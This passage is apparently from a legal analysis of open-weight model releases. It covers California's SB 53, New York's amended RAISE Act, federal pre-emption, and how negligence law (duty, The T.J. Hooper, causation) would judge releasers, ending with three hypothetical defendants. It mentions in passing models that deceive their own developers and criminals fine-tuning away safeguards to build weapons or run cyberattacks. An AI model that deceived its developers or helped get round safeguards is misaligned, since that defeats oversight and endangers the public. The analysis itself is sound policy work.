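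In their final form, both laws require the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but neither imposes a general duty to manage them with reasonable care. A developer that has published its weights can comply with both laws, because their requirements apply at or before release, or when the developer learns of an incident.

### What SB 53 requires before release

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reprints the enacted text, which covers "frontier developers", those that use or intend to use more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model. The law places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, because the law defines deploying as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

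A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it reviews both before deployment. The framework must also cover cybersecurity, but only for "unreleased model weights", so a developer does not have to protect weights it has released. When a large developer deploys a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. A smaller frontier developer needs to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

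None of this sets a minimum level of safety. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that finds strangers could cheaply train its model to help make a biological weapon can still publish the weights without breaking SB 53, as long as it reports the finding honestly and its framework does not rule out release. The legislature did state that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it put that statement among its reasons for passing the law and did not make it a duty.

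The closest requirement to a rule of conduct is that a large developer must follow its own framework. If it does not, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in on an average day. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignores its duties does not face it.

Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 with almost the same complaint it had made about SB 1047. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the 2 September version, it objected that developers would have to plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario". The complaint is much weaker against SB 53 because the bill let developers choose their own tests and thresholds, although the 2 September version required more detail than the final law.

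A bigger problem is that the law leaves out many open models. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for singling out models by size and cost, but SB 53 also relies on the size of the training run. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times higher than the one in the European Union's AI Act. The California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose a catastrophic risk in future and require another law. Openly released models are often of these kinds. The law also seems to exclude anyone who fine-tunes a released model unless their own computing exceeds the threshold, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that person has used or intends to use.

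### Incidents involving released copies

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 1047 would have limited reporting to incidents that affected the original model or derivatives under the developer's control. SB 53 has no such limit and refers to incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models".

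An unmodified copy of a released model is presumably still one of the developer's models. Whether a fine-tuned copy counts is less certain, because SB 53 does not define derivatives. A court would probably include a slightly modified copy, since the law tells courts to interpret it liberally and a criminal could otherwise end the developer's reporting duty with a little fine-tuning.

The releaser does not have to look for incidents. The developer of a hosted model might find one in its own records, but a releaser might first read about an attack in a newspaper, when the authorities would learn little from a report. A warning before the attack would be more useful, but the law mostly requires reports only after someone has been hurt. If a releaser learns that a group has trained a downloaded copy to design pathogens but has not yet used it, that does not seem to count as a critical safety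 incident, which requires actual harm or a model that deceives its own developer.

The law also excludes many cyberattacks. The July version of the bill covered a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. It would therefore exclude a break-in in which a criminal directs a downloaded model through each step, however much damage followed. This omission is serious for open weights because no safeguard inside the weights has yet proved durable against hacking.

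### The shutdown disclosure that lawmakers dropped

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that SB 53 require developers only to disclose whether they had this ability. The committee's hearing analysis, *SB 53* (2025), noted that open-weight models "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance", so it limited the disclosure requirement to developers that kept control of their models.

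CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces an amended text of the bill with a clause that applied only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer". The clause required the developer to say whether it could promptly shut down copies that it "owned and controlled". It was still in the bill on 2 September, but amendments on 5 September replaced it with a general requirement to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

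Deleting this clause made little difference for open releases, because the committee had already excused exactly those developers who would have answered no. Nearly all developers of hosted models would have answered yes, so the public would have learned little from their answers either. A more useful clause would have required every developer to state, before release, which of its controls would stop working once others had the weights. Developers that release weights could easily have complied, since they would only have had to disclose limits such as being unable to recall a model.

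The same amendments removed a more important requirement, that developers publish their reasons for deploying a model and any limitations in the assessments they had relied on. When a release is irreversible, the decision to publish the model is the one that most needs explaining. Under the final law, a large developer must describe how it generally makes such decisions and summarise its risk assessments, but does not have to explain why it judged a particular release acceptable.

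### New York's ban on unreasonable releases

New York's legislature initially went much further. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), as the legislature passed it that year, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused through specified weapons or through crimes a model committed largely without supervision. Deployment included making a model available to copy or modify. As with SB 1047's similar ban, a developer could always comply by withholding the weights. Because New York's ban concerned the risk that deployment would create, a developer could also argue that its model added little to the existing risk.

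The bill also restricted responsibility for other people's crimes. If a person had inflicted the harm, it counted against the developer only if all of these were true:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it

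The word "probable" might have weakened the ban a lot. A developer that saw a 1-in-1,000 chance of a terrorist attack could say that the attack was possible but not probable, even though a reasonable person might refuse to run that risk with thousands of lives. A court could have read the word less literally, since Cardozo also required a probable danger in the Buick case and did not mean that most Buicks would crash. Under the last condition, a victim's advocate would call hosting the model a security measure that could have prevented the attack, and the developer would reply that it had no duty to choose a different business.

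Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, only after she and the legislature had agreed on changes. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the weaker requirements to a clash between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul explained the changes by saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending act repealed and replaced the whole article that contained the ban.

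| | Text passed in 2025 | Text agreed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Prohibited if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Safeguards | Implement appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | Publish a framework describing them, and follow it |
| Tests | Examine whether modification could increase the risk; keep records that let others repeat the tests | Publish summaries of risk assessments |
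| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Included malicious use of the weights, if it clearly showed an increased risk | Mostly incidents that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic damage |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus some smaller models trained from them | Over 10^26 operations |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

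The new text also dropped a rule about distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its answers. The 2025 version covered a distilled model if the computing power used to make it cost more than $5 million. The rule could have applied to a fairly small model that runs on ordinary equipment, if its developer was large enough for the law to apply.

Hochul's complaint about specificity was reasonable, since nobody knew how a court would interpret "unreasonable risk" for a released model. But the legislature could have made the ban more specific, for example by listing the tests a developer must run before publishing weights. Instead, the amendments removed the ban and kept the disclosure requirements. New York may still add detail. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the new law, a broad power that California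 did not give its own agency.

### The threat of federal pre-emption

Federal law can displace state law, an effect lawyers call pre-emption. President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". In a later policy framework, his administration asked for pre-emption of state laws that regulate AI development. In April 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine said both the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

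An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the federal government would have to persuade a court that the statute was invalid, or Congress would have to pass a law overriding it. A disclosure requirement should be easier to defend than a ban on release, because it costs a large company little and leaves it free to publish. SB 53 lets California accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. If Congress did override these laws, whether victims could still sue for negligence would depend on the wording of the federal statute. A statute that displaced only state disclosure rules would preserve those claims, while one that displaced all state law on AI development might not.

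### Four ways to write lost control into a law

Legislators have tried several answers to the problem that a releaser cannot control its copies, and SB 1047 combined three of them.

| Drafting answer | Example | What it gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the duty to copies the developer controls | SB 1047's shutdown duty | Does not demand the impossible | The duty ends for every copy the developer gives away |
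| Require whatever is feasible | SB 1047's duty to make a model's actions traceable as far as reasonably possible | Becomes stricter as technology improves | Asks little when no safeguard works |
| Require reasonable care | SB 1047's protocol and testing duties | Makes developers plan for misuse, and may require them to withhold a model | Developers cannot be sure what a court will accept |
| Require disclosure only | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Easy to comply with and fairly easy to check | Permits a dangerous release if the developer is honest about it |

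Limiting a duty to copies the developer controls suits duties to shut down a model or protect it from theft. It doesn't suit duties to test a model or add safeguards, because a developer can complete those before release. The limit can also create a bad incentive, since a company with expensive duties for a hosted model and none for published copies can save money by publishing the weights.

A feasibility clause may give developers more flexibility, depending on when a court assesses what was feasible. Suppose a law requires developers to label AI-generated images to the extent technically feasible. A developer that hosts its model can label every image, while one that releases the weights can include labeling software, which users can delete. If the court takes the release as given, the developer has complied by supplying the best label available. If the court considers the time before release,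 the developer could have hosted the model and kept the labels working, so publishing the weights broke the law. The first reading is more likely, because a legislature that wanted to ban open image models would probably say so.

Unlike reasonable care, feasibility also ignores the size of the risk. In the earlier worked example, reasonable care did not require the $5 million safeguard when the risk was 1 in 1,000. A strict feasibility clause might require it, because the developer could have installed it. But if every known safeguard fails on a very dangerous model, a feasibility clause may require nothing more, while a reasonable person would keep the weights private.

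Care is therefore the only one of the four that reliably addresses whether a model should be released at all. It also creates uncertainty, which New York's governor was unwilling to accept. Disclosure avoids that uncertainty by leaving the decision to the developer, which is acceptable if publicity, customers or the threat of a lawsuit will discourage reckless releases. Those pressures are weaker for a company that gives its model away to strangers, although a large company still has a reputation and assets to lose.

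### Whether disclosure is evidence of care

A published framework can help either side in a later lawsuit. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its experts will try to fine-tune every model for biological attacks before release. If the experts test thoroughly and find little danger, the published summary can help the developer counter hindsight bias. If the developer skips the test to meet a deadline, it has broken SB 53, and a victim can point out that the developer itself thought the test necessary.

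A developer's published warning that its safeguards are easy to remove can also show that it foresaw the danger. The warning does not make the release reasonable, because strangers who might die in an attack have not agreed to the risk simply because a company disclosed it on its website.

A framework is harder to interpret if it doesn't cover what happens when strangers modify the model. SB 53 does not expressly require that discussion, so a releaser could publish a compliant framework that deals mainly with the version it intends people to use. The omission would at least be public, and a victim could compare the framework with those of more careful developers. As more companies publish frameworks, courts will have better evidence of common practice than they had in 2024.

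But SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible. A company that commits to five demanding tests and completes four has violated its framework, even though it has done more than a company that complies by promising and completing one easy test. A sensible lawyer would therefore advise a cautious, general framework. SB 53 also requires only summaries of risk assessments, which companies can redact to protect trade secrets or public safety. New York's original bill would have required records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and those would have been much better evidence.

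An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits every year from 2030, which might have improved the evidence. The working group had argued, in a report quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that outside verification could help companies show they followed best practice, "potentially reducing their liability exposure". The bill's audits would have done less than that, because auditors would have checked whether a developer had substantially followed its own protocol, and a company with a weak protocol could have passed. Lawmakers removed the requirement before the final vote.

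Complying with SB 53 does not protect a developer from other claims. The law's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, and it leaves existing rights and remedies in place. A developer can therefore publish every required document on time, follow its framework exactly, and still have to persuade a jury that releasing the weights was reasonable.

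## 2025 and 2026: how negligence law would judge an open release now

The jury would have to apply ordinary negligence law, because neither California nor New York has a statute imposing a general duty of care on developers of frontier models. Courts do not need to wait for such a statute, as the law professor Bryan Choi argued in a 2024 essay quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?*

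Courts have begun to hear negligence claims against AI developers, but over services the developers ran themselves. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists suits against Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI, none of which concerns released weights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a role-playing chatbot had caused her son's suicide. According to the AI policy group Fathom, the court let her negligence claim proceed because the developers had allegedly known of the risks when they released the chatbot to the public. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they had been careless. Any account of how a court would treat an open release is therefore a prediction from older cases and legal scholarship.

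### Whether a releaser owes a duty

The general duty to take reasonable care applies to AI developers by default, according to *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND. An essay on the legal site Lawfare adds that developers owe this duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, and that it covers the careless release of a system.

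A developer that gives model weights away still has a duty of care. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces the idea of an exemption for open-source developers to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. He is right that generosity does not excuse carelessness, but the public benefits of open weights still matter when a court decides whether a particular release was careless.

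A releaser's best chance of avoiding a trial is to persuade the judge that it owed no duty to the victims of other people's crimes. Ramakrishnan explains that judges use such rulings to protect ordinary business from lawsuits. For example, car dealers do not have to check whether their customers have driving licences. California's courts make such rulings too, despite the state's broad presumption of a duty. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman said she had caught Covid-19 from her husband, who had caught it at work. The California Supreme Court held that his employer owed her no duty, even though it could have foreseen her infection, partly because of how such claims would affect the community.

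Courts have been more willing to find a duty when a defendant has something exceptionally dangerous. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court held that an organisation with a stock of anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A model that its developer knows can help someone make a pathogen is comparable, although the developer releases it deliberately instead of failing to prevent a theft. A California court would probably recognise a duty in that case. It might well refuse to make developers liable for every fraud committed with an open model, because a model that is useful for most kinds of office work and only slightly useful to criminals is more like a car than like anthrax.

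The developer cannot choose which state's law applies, because that depends partly on where the harm occurs. According to the RAND report, states will probably differ over the misuse of AI, as they have over guns. Since anyone can run published weights anywhere, a single attack that affects several states could expose the developer to lawsuits under each state's law.

Victims of an open release may also have no good alternative to a negligence claim. Products liability, which sometimes lets a victim recover without proving fault, covers only products sold or distributed commercially, and state courts have not settled whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan thinks products liability would almost certainly not cover weights that a developer gave away without a commercial motive. It might cover weights that a company published to increase demand for something else it sells.

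### What a developer can foresee now

Harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks is no longer "entirely theoretical", the phrase used in August 2024 by the coalition that asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

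After this report, a developer that releases a capable open model could hardly claim it had no reason to expect criminals to use it for hacking. The report is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because it describes familiar kinds of attack and some attackers did not need open weights.

For harms that have not happened yet, the RAND report says the lack of past cases helps the developer argue that the harm was not foreseeable, while public debate about the risk and the precautions leading developers take against it help the victim argue that it was. Developers have also published their own warnings. OpenAI did so when it released gpt-oss, and DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 warned that further fine-tuning could undermine a public model's safety protections.

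Some warnings are more specific. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its co-founder Jack Clark predicted that Chinese open models would have the same abilities within a year and a half. Ramakrishnan cites both statements, and the victim of a later attack using an open model could cite them too.

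But nobody can foresee everything that people might do with a general-purpose model. Ramakrishnan contrasts it with a narrow model, such as self-driving car software, whose developer has far fewer possible misuses to consider. Under negligence law, the developer need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact method. However, courts disagree about how generally the harm can be described. Some hold a defendant responsible for another person's crime only if it was "readily or especially foreseeable", as the RAND report puts it. A judge who took that approach might accept that a releaser could foresee data theft but not an attack on a city's water supply.

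Some foreseeable harms do not involve a criminal. Suppose a teenager downloads a model and it encourages him to hurt himself, because the developer never tested it for that tendency. The lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI have made this danger obvious to developers. Ramakrishnan notes that open release makes the danger worse, since a developer that discovers the flaw later cannot correct the copies people have downloaded or refer a user to someone who can help.

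### Common practice and *The T.J. Hooper*

Even if the harm was foreseeable, the victim has to show that the developer took less care than a careful developer would have. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* says lawyers have struggled to build negligence claims against software developers because nobody could say what standard of care the developers owed. Courts therefore look at what other companies do. If most of them take a precaution, the RAND report says, courts usually treat a failure to take it as strong evidence of negligence.

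But a company cannot prove that it was careful just by showing that its competitors were no better. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Judge Learned Hand's decisions about tugs and barges. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Hand found that their masters would have sheltered in Delaware Bay if they had heard the weather reports. Only one company on the coast regularly supplied its tugs with receivers, so the owners had followed common practice. Hand still held them responsible. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must decide what care requires. Receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, and they could warn crews of storms they had no other way of knowing about.

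For open weights, the nearest thing to the radio receiver is worst-case testing, such as OpenAI's training of gpt-oss for harm before its release. Other leading releasers have described different measures:

- Meta's model card for Llama 4, also from 2025, reported expert-designed tests of whether the model would help people plan attacks with chemical or biological weapons, and an assessment of its hacking ability. It did not describe training the model for harm.
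- DeepSeek's *Nature* paper rated R1 about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer when combined with a separate system for controlling risks. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave that system out.
- In December 2026 DeepSeek went further and published conditions under which it would restrict the release of weights.

Worst-case tests were still rare in October 2025, so a developer that skipped them then could truthfully say that nearly everyone else did too. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, that would help its defence but not settle the matter. The victim would reply that OpenAI had publicly described the method in August 2025, and that the test is cheap compared with training. A $2 million test, for example, would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million model.

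The comparison with radio is limited because the tugs' masters could have learned what they needed to know from a weather report, whereas a worst-case test shows only what one team managed to do with the model. A small developer also lacks OpenAI's experts and training methods. A court should take that into account, but it might still expect the developer to hire outside testers or to show that its model was clearly weaker than one already tested.

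Industry practice also changes as companies publish what they do. The RAND report encourages safety-minded developers to publicise their procedures because courts may then hold others to them. A developer that releases a model in 2027 will find it harder to defend skipping the tests than it would have in early 2025.

### Whether publishing can itself be careless

A developer might run every standard test, publish a dangerous model, and argue that it had taken reasonable care. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* predicts that this argument would often succeed. In the essay's example, OpenAI does all the usual training, testing and evaluation before releasing a model, and someone then gets round its safeguards to run a huge internet scam. OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The essay's reason is that courts seldom ask whether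 a careful person should have gone ahead at all, a habit that Shavell described.

Ramakrishnan disagrees with Gabriel Weil, a law professor who argues that negligence law does not cover a danger that no known precaution could have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the decision to go ahead careless. His best example is *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone". He adds that society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but has no similar custom of accepting the release of dangerous AI. He found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In the suits he examined, developers said they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks a developer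 that admitted it could not reduce a serious danger, but had released the model anyway, would invite punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument on open weights. The scam in the Noema essay involved a hosted model, whose owner can respond when safeguards fail, so knowing that the safeguards are imperfect does not make release obviously unreasonable. A developer that publishes weights knows that some people will remove the safeguards and that it will be unable to respond. But *Lance* is narrower than a victim would need. It applies to a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take, whereas a dangerous open model may be very useful to nearly everyone who downloads it.

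A court would therefore have to weigh those benefits. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model good at finding weaknesses in software. Publishing it may help some criminals, but it may help defenders more, especially if criminals already have similar tools. The court could also consider options between full release and no release. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the choice between "open" and "closed" a dangerous oversimplification. A developer could, for instance, give the weights to maintainers of important software a few months before everyone else. If that would have preserved most of the benefit and prevented the attack, immediate publication would be harder to defend.

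### Causation when similar models are already public

Even when the victim proves that the release was careless, the developer can still win if the same harm would have happened without the release. This defence becomes stronger as more open models appear.

Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks on hospitals in a year, and 20 would succeed with the open models already available. A developer then carelessly publishes a better model, all the criminals switch to it, and 25 attacks succeed. If the original 20 would have succeeded anyway, the release caused five of the 25, or 20%. Each hospital has to prove that the release more likely than not made the difference in its own case. If nobody can tell which five attacks the release caused, each hospital can show only a 20% chance, so all 25 claims fail.

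More generally, if *a* attacks would have succeeded without the new model and *b* succeed with it, the share that the release caused is

(b − a) / b

which is more than half only if b is more than twice a. On statistics alone, a careless releaser would pay nothing until its model had more than doubled the number of successful attacks. If the number rose from 20 to 50, every hospital could claim, because the share would be 60%, and the releaser would pay for 50 attacks even though it had caused only 30.

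A victim with more specific evidence can make a stronger case. A hospital might show that its defences had repeatedly stopped attackers who used older models. It might also show that the new model had made attacks so cheap that criminals began to target hospitals they would previously have ignored. The National Cyber Security Centre's finding that attacks have become faster and cheaper, but not new in kind, could help either side. The developer would argue that the criminal could have carried out the attack without its model, while the hospital would argue that he would not have attempted it if attacks had remained slower and more expensive.

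The defence is troubling when every developer can use it, and SB 1047's but-for test raised the same problem. If five developers carelessly publish equally dangerous models, each can argue that the attacker could have used one of the other four. The victim then gets nothing, even though the attack would have been impossible if all five had been careful.

Courts have rejected similar reasoning when two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house. Both are liable, even though either fire alone would have been enough. That rule does not quite fit here, because the attacker used only one of the models, but the principle that one person's carelessness should not excuse another's still applies. The excuse is much stronger if the other models were reasonable to release, for example because they had large benefits for defenders. The attacker would then have had a suitable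 model even if every developer had taken care.

A court asks whether the developer was careless at the time of release, so the first developer to release a model with a dangerous ability cannot defend its decision by citing models that came later. If the attack happened after those models appeared, the developer may still be able to cite them to dispute causation, and could then escape liability because others had made the same mistake.

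Judges sometimes relax the rules on causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard. Nobody had seen the sailor for more than five hours when the crew noticed he was missing, and a search might well have failed, but the shipowner had to pay full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act was careless because it made a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be similarly lenient towards victims with strong evidence that an AI developer was careless.

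A court could also divide the damages among developers by market share. The California Supreme Court did this in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), for women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, because many companies had made the same drug and few women could identify which company had made the one their mother took. This approach would work badly for AI models, because they differ in how dangerous they are and the most downloaded model is not necessarily the one that criminals prefer. New York's highest court refused to extend it to handguns in *Hamilton*, partly because guns are not interchangeable.

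### Tracing the harm through later versions

To sue the developer, the victim must first find out which model the attacker used. A downloaded copy leaves no records with the developer, so unless the police recover the attacker's computer, the victim may never know. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to choose open release, the riskier method, because it makes harm harder to trace to them. Under negligence law, they have to weigh that advantage against a greater chance that a court will find the release careless, but he argues that nothing would offset it under strict liability.

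The attacker may also have used a version that someone else had modified. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, distinguish modifications that improve a model's abilities from those that weaken its safeguards, and note that people can increase the risk in either way without meaning to. They doubt that the original developer can predict or prevent the risks of every modification. The people who modify a model may be no better placed to do so, because they often lack information about how it works. The original developer can reduce that problem by publishing its test results.

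Every developer who releases weights expects someone to remove the model's refusals, so that change alone would seldom relieve the developer of responsibility. The developer would have a much better defence if a stranger had spent months adding weapons knowledge that the model lacked. Most disputes would fall between these cases, but experts could at least compare the altered version with the original weights, which would still be available.

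Harm can also come from a modifier who is honest but careless. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university fine-tunes a developer's model badly to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient suffers. He thinks the university should be responsible for the harm, and the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. A developer that publishes its weights for everyone has reason to expect some careless users. But it can also expect a hospital or university to test a medical system before using it on patients, so the university remains the more sensible defendant.

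California's Civil Code now prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. This helps victims when a model causes harm without human direction, but a developer can still blame a person who modified or misused the model.

Some advocates of open models think developers already face too much of this kind of responsibility. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to efforts in California, New York and other states to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification, and warns that these reforms would discourage open development at the frontier. Ramakrishnan shares part of this concern and thinks courts may need to limit the duty of care in many situations, because developers would struggle to insure against every misuse and might withhold useful models. But he calls the view that developers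 should have no liability for misuse "indefensible".

Finally, the victim must have suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates. Negligence law readily covers injury, death and property damage, but purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. This protects releasers from many claims over cyberattacks. A shop that loses a week's sales because an attack has shut down its supplier's computers may have no claim, however careless the release was, although the law does recognise the harm if a hospital patient dies because an attack has disabled equipment.

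### Three releasers on trial

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each publish the weights of a different large model in late 2026. In each case a criminal later fine-tunes the model, uses it to make a toxin, and kills a dozen people. The police find the altered model on his computer. The victims' families sue in California.

Alder filtered dangerous biology out of its training data and hired outside specialists to try to train the model to cause harm, using the best methods they knew. They concluded that it offered little that existing open models did not, and Alder kept their report. The criminal succeeded with a training method invented a year after the release. A court would probably find that Alder owed the victims a duty of care and had met it. The company did more than most of its competitors, it had no reason to think the remaining risk was serious, and the jury can see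 from the report how the risk looked at the time. The main danger for Alder is that the jury will judge it in hindsight, because the families will ask why the specialists failed to think of the new method.

Birch published its model's scores on ordinary benchmarks and the rate at which it refused harmful requests. It never tested whether the model could be fine-tuned for harm, and its lawyers note that most releasers hadn't either. After *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury could easily find this careless despite that custom, since the test was well known and affordable. But the families must also prove that testing would have changed the outcome. They can ask experts to test the published weights now, using only methods available at release. Birch will probably lose if the experts quickly produce a dangerous version, because the families can then argue that a careful developer would have seen the same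 result and kept the weights private. If the experts find nothing alarming, the missing test made no difference, and Birch will probably win despite its carelessness.

Cedar ran the test and found that after two weeks of fine-tuning, its model could give someone real help in making a toxin, far more than any other open model could. Its safety staff advised against release, but the company published the weights to get ahead of a competitor. Of the three, Cedar is by far the most likely to lose. Its own records prove that it foresaw the harm, and it cannot say that the criminal had an equally good alternative. It can argue that it owed no duty to the victims of a stranger's crime, or that the model's benefits justified the risk. A judge might accept the argument about duty, but a jury is unlikely to accept the one about benefits, because Cedar could have provided most of them by hosting the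 model. The jury might also award punitive damages because Cedar knowingly ignored the danger.

Cedar's lawyers may regret that the company ran the test. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating risks, because their records become evidence against them. But Birch's example suggests that ignorance does little to protect a developer that releases its weights. Birch gave its weights to everyone, so the families' experts can examine them, whereas a company that hosts its model can keep outsiders from doing so unless a court orders it to hand the weights over.
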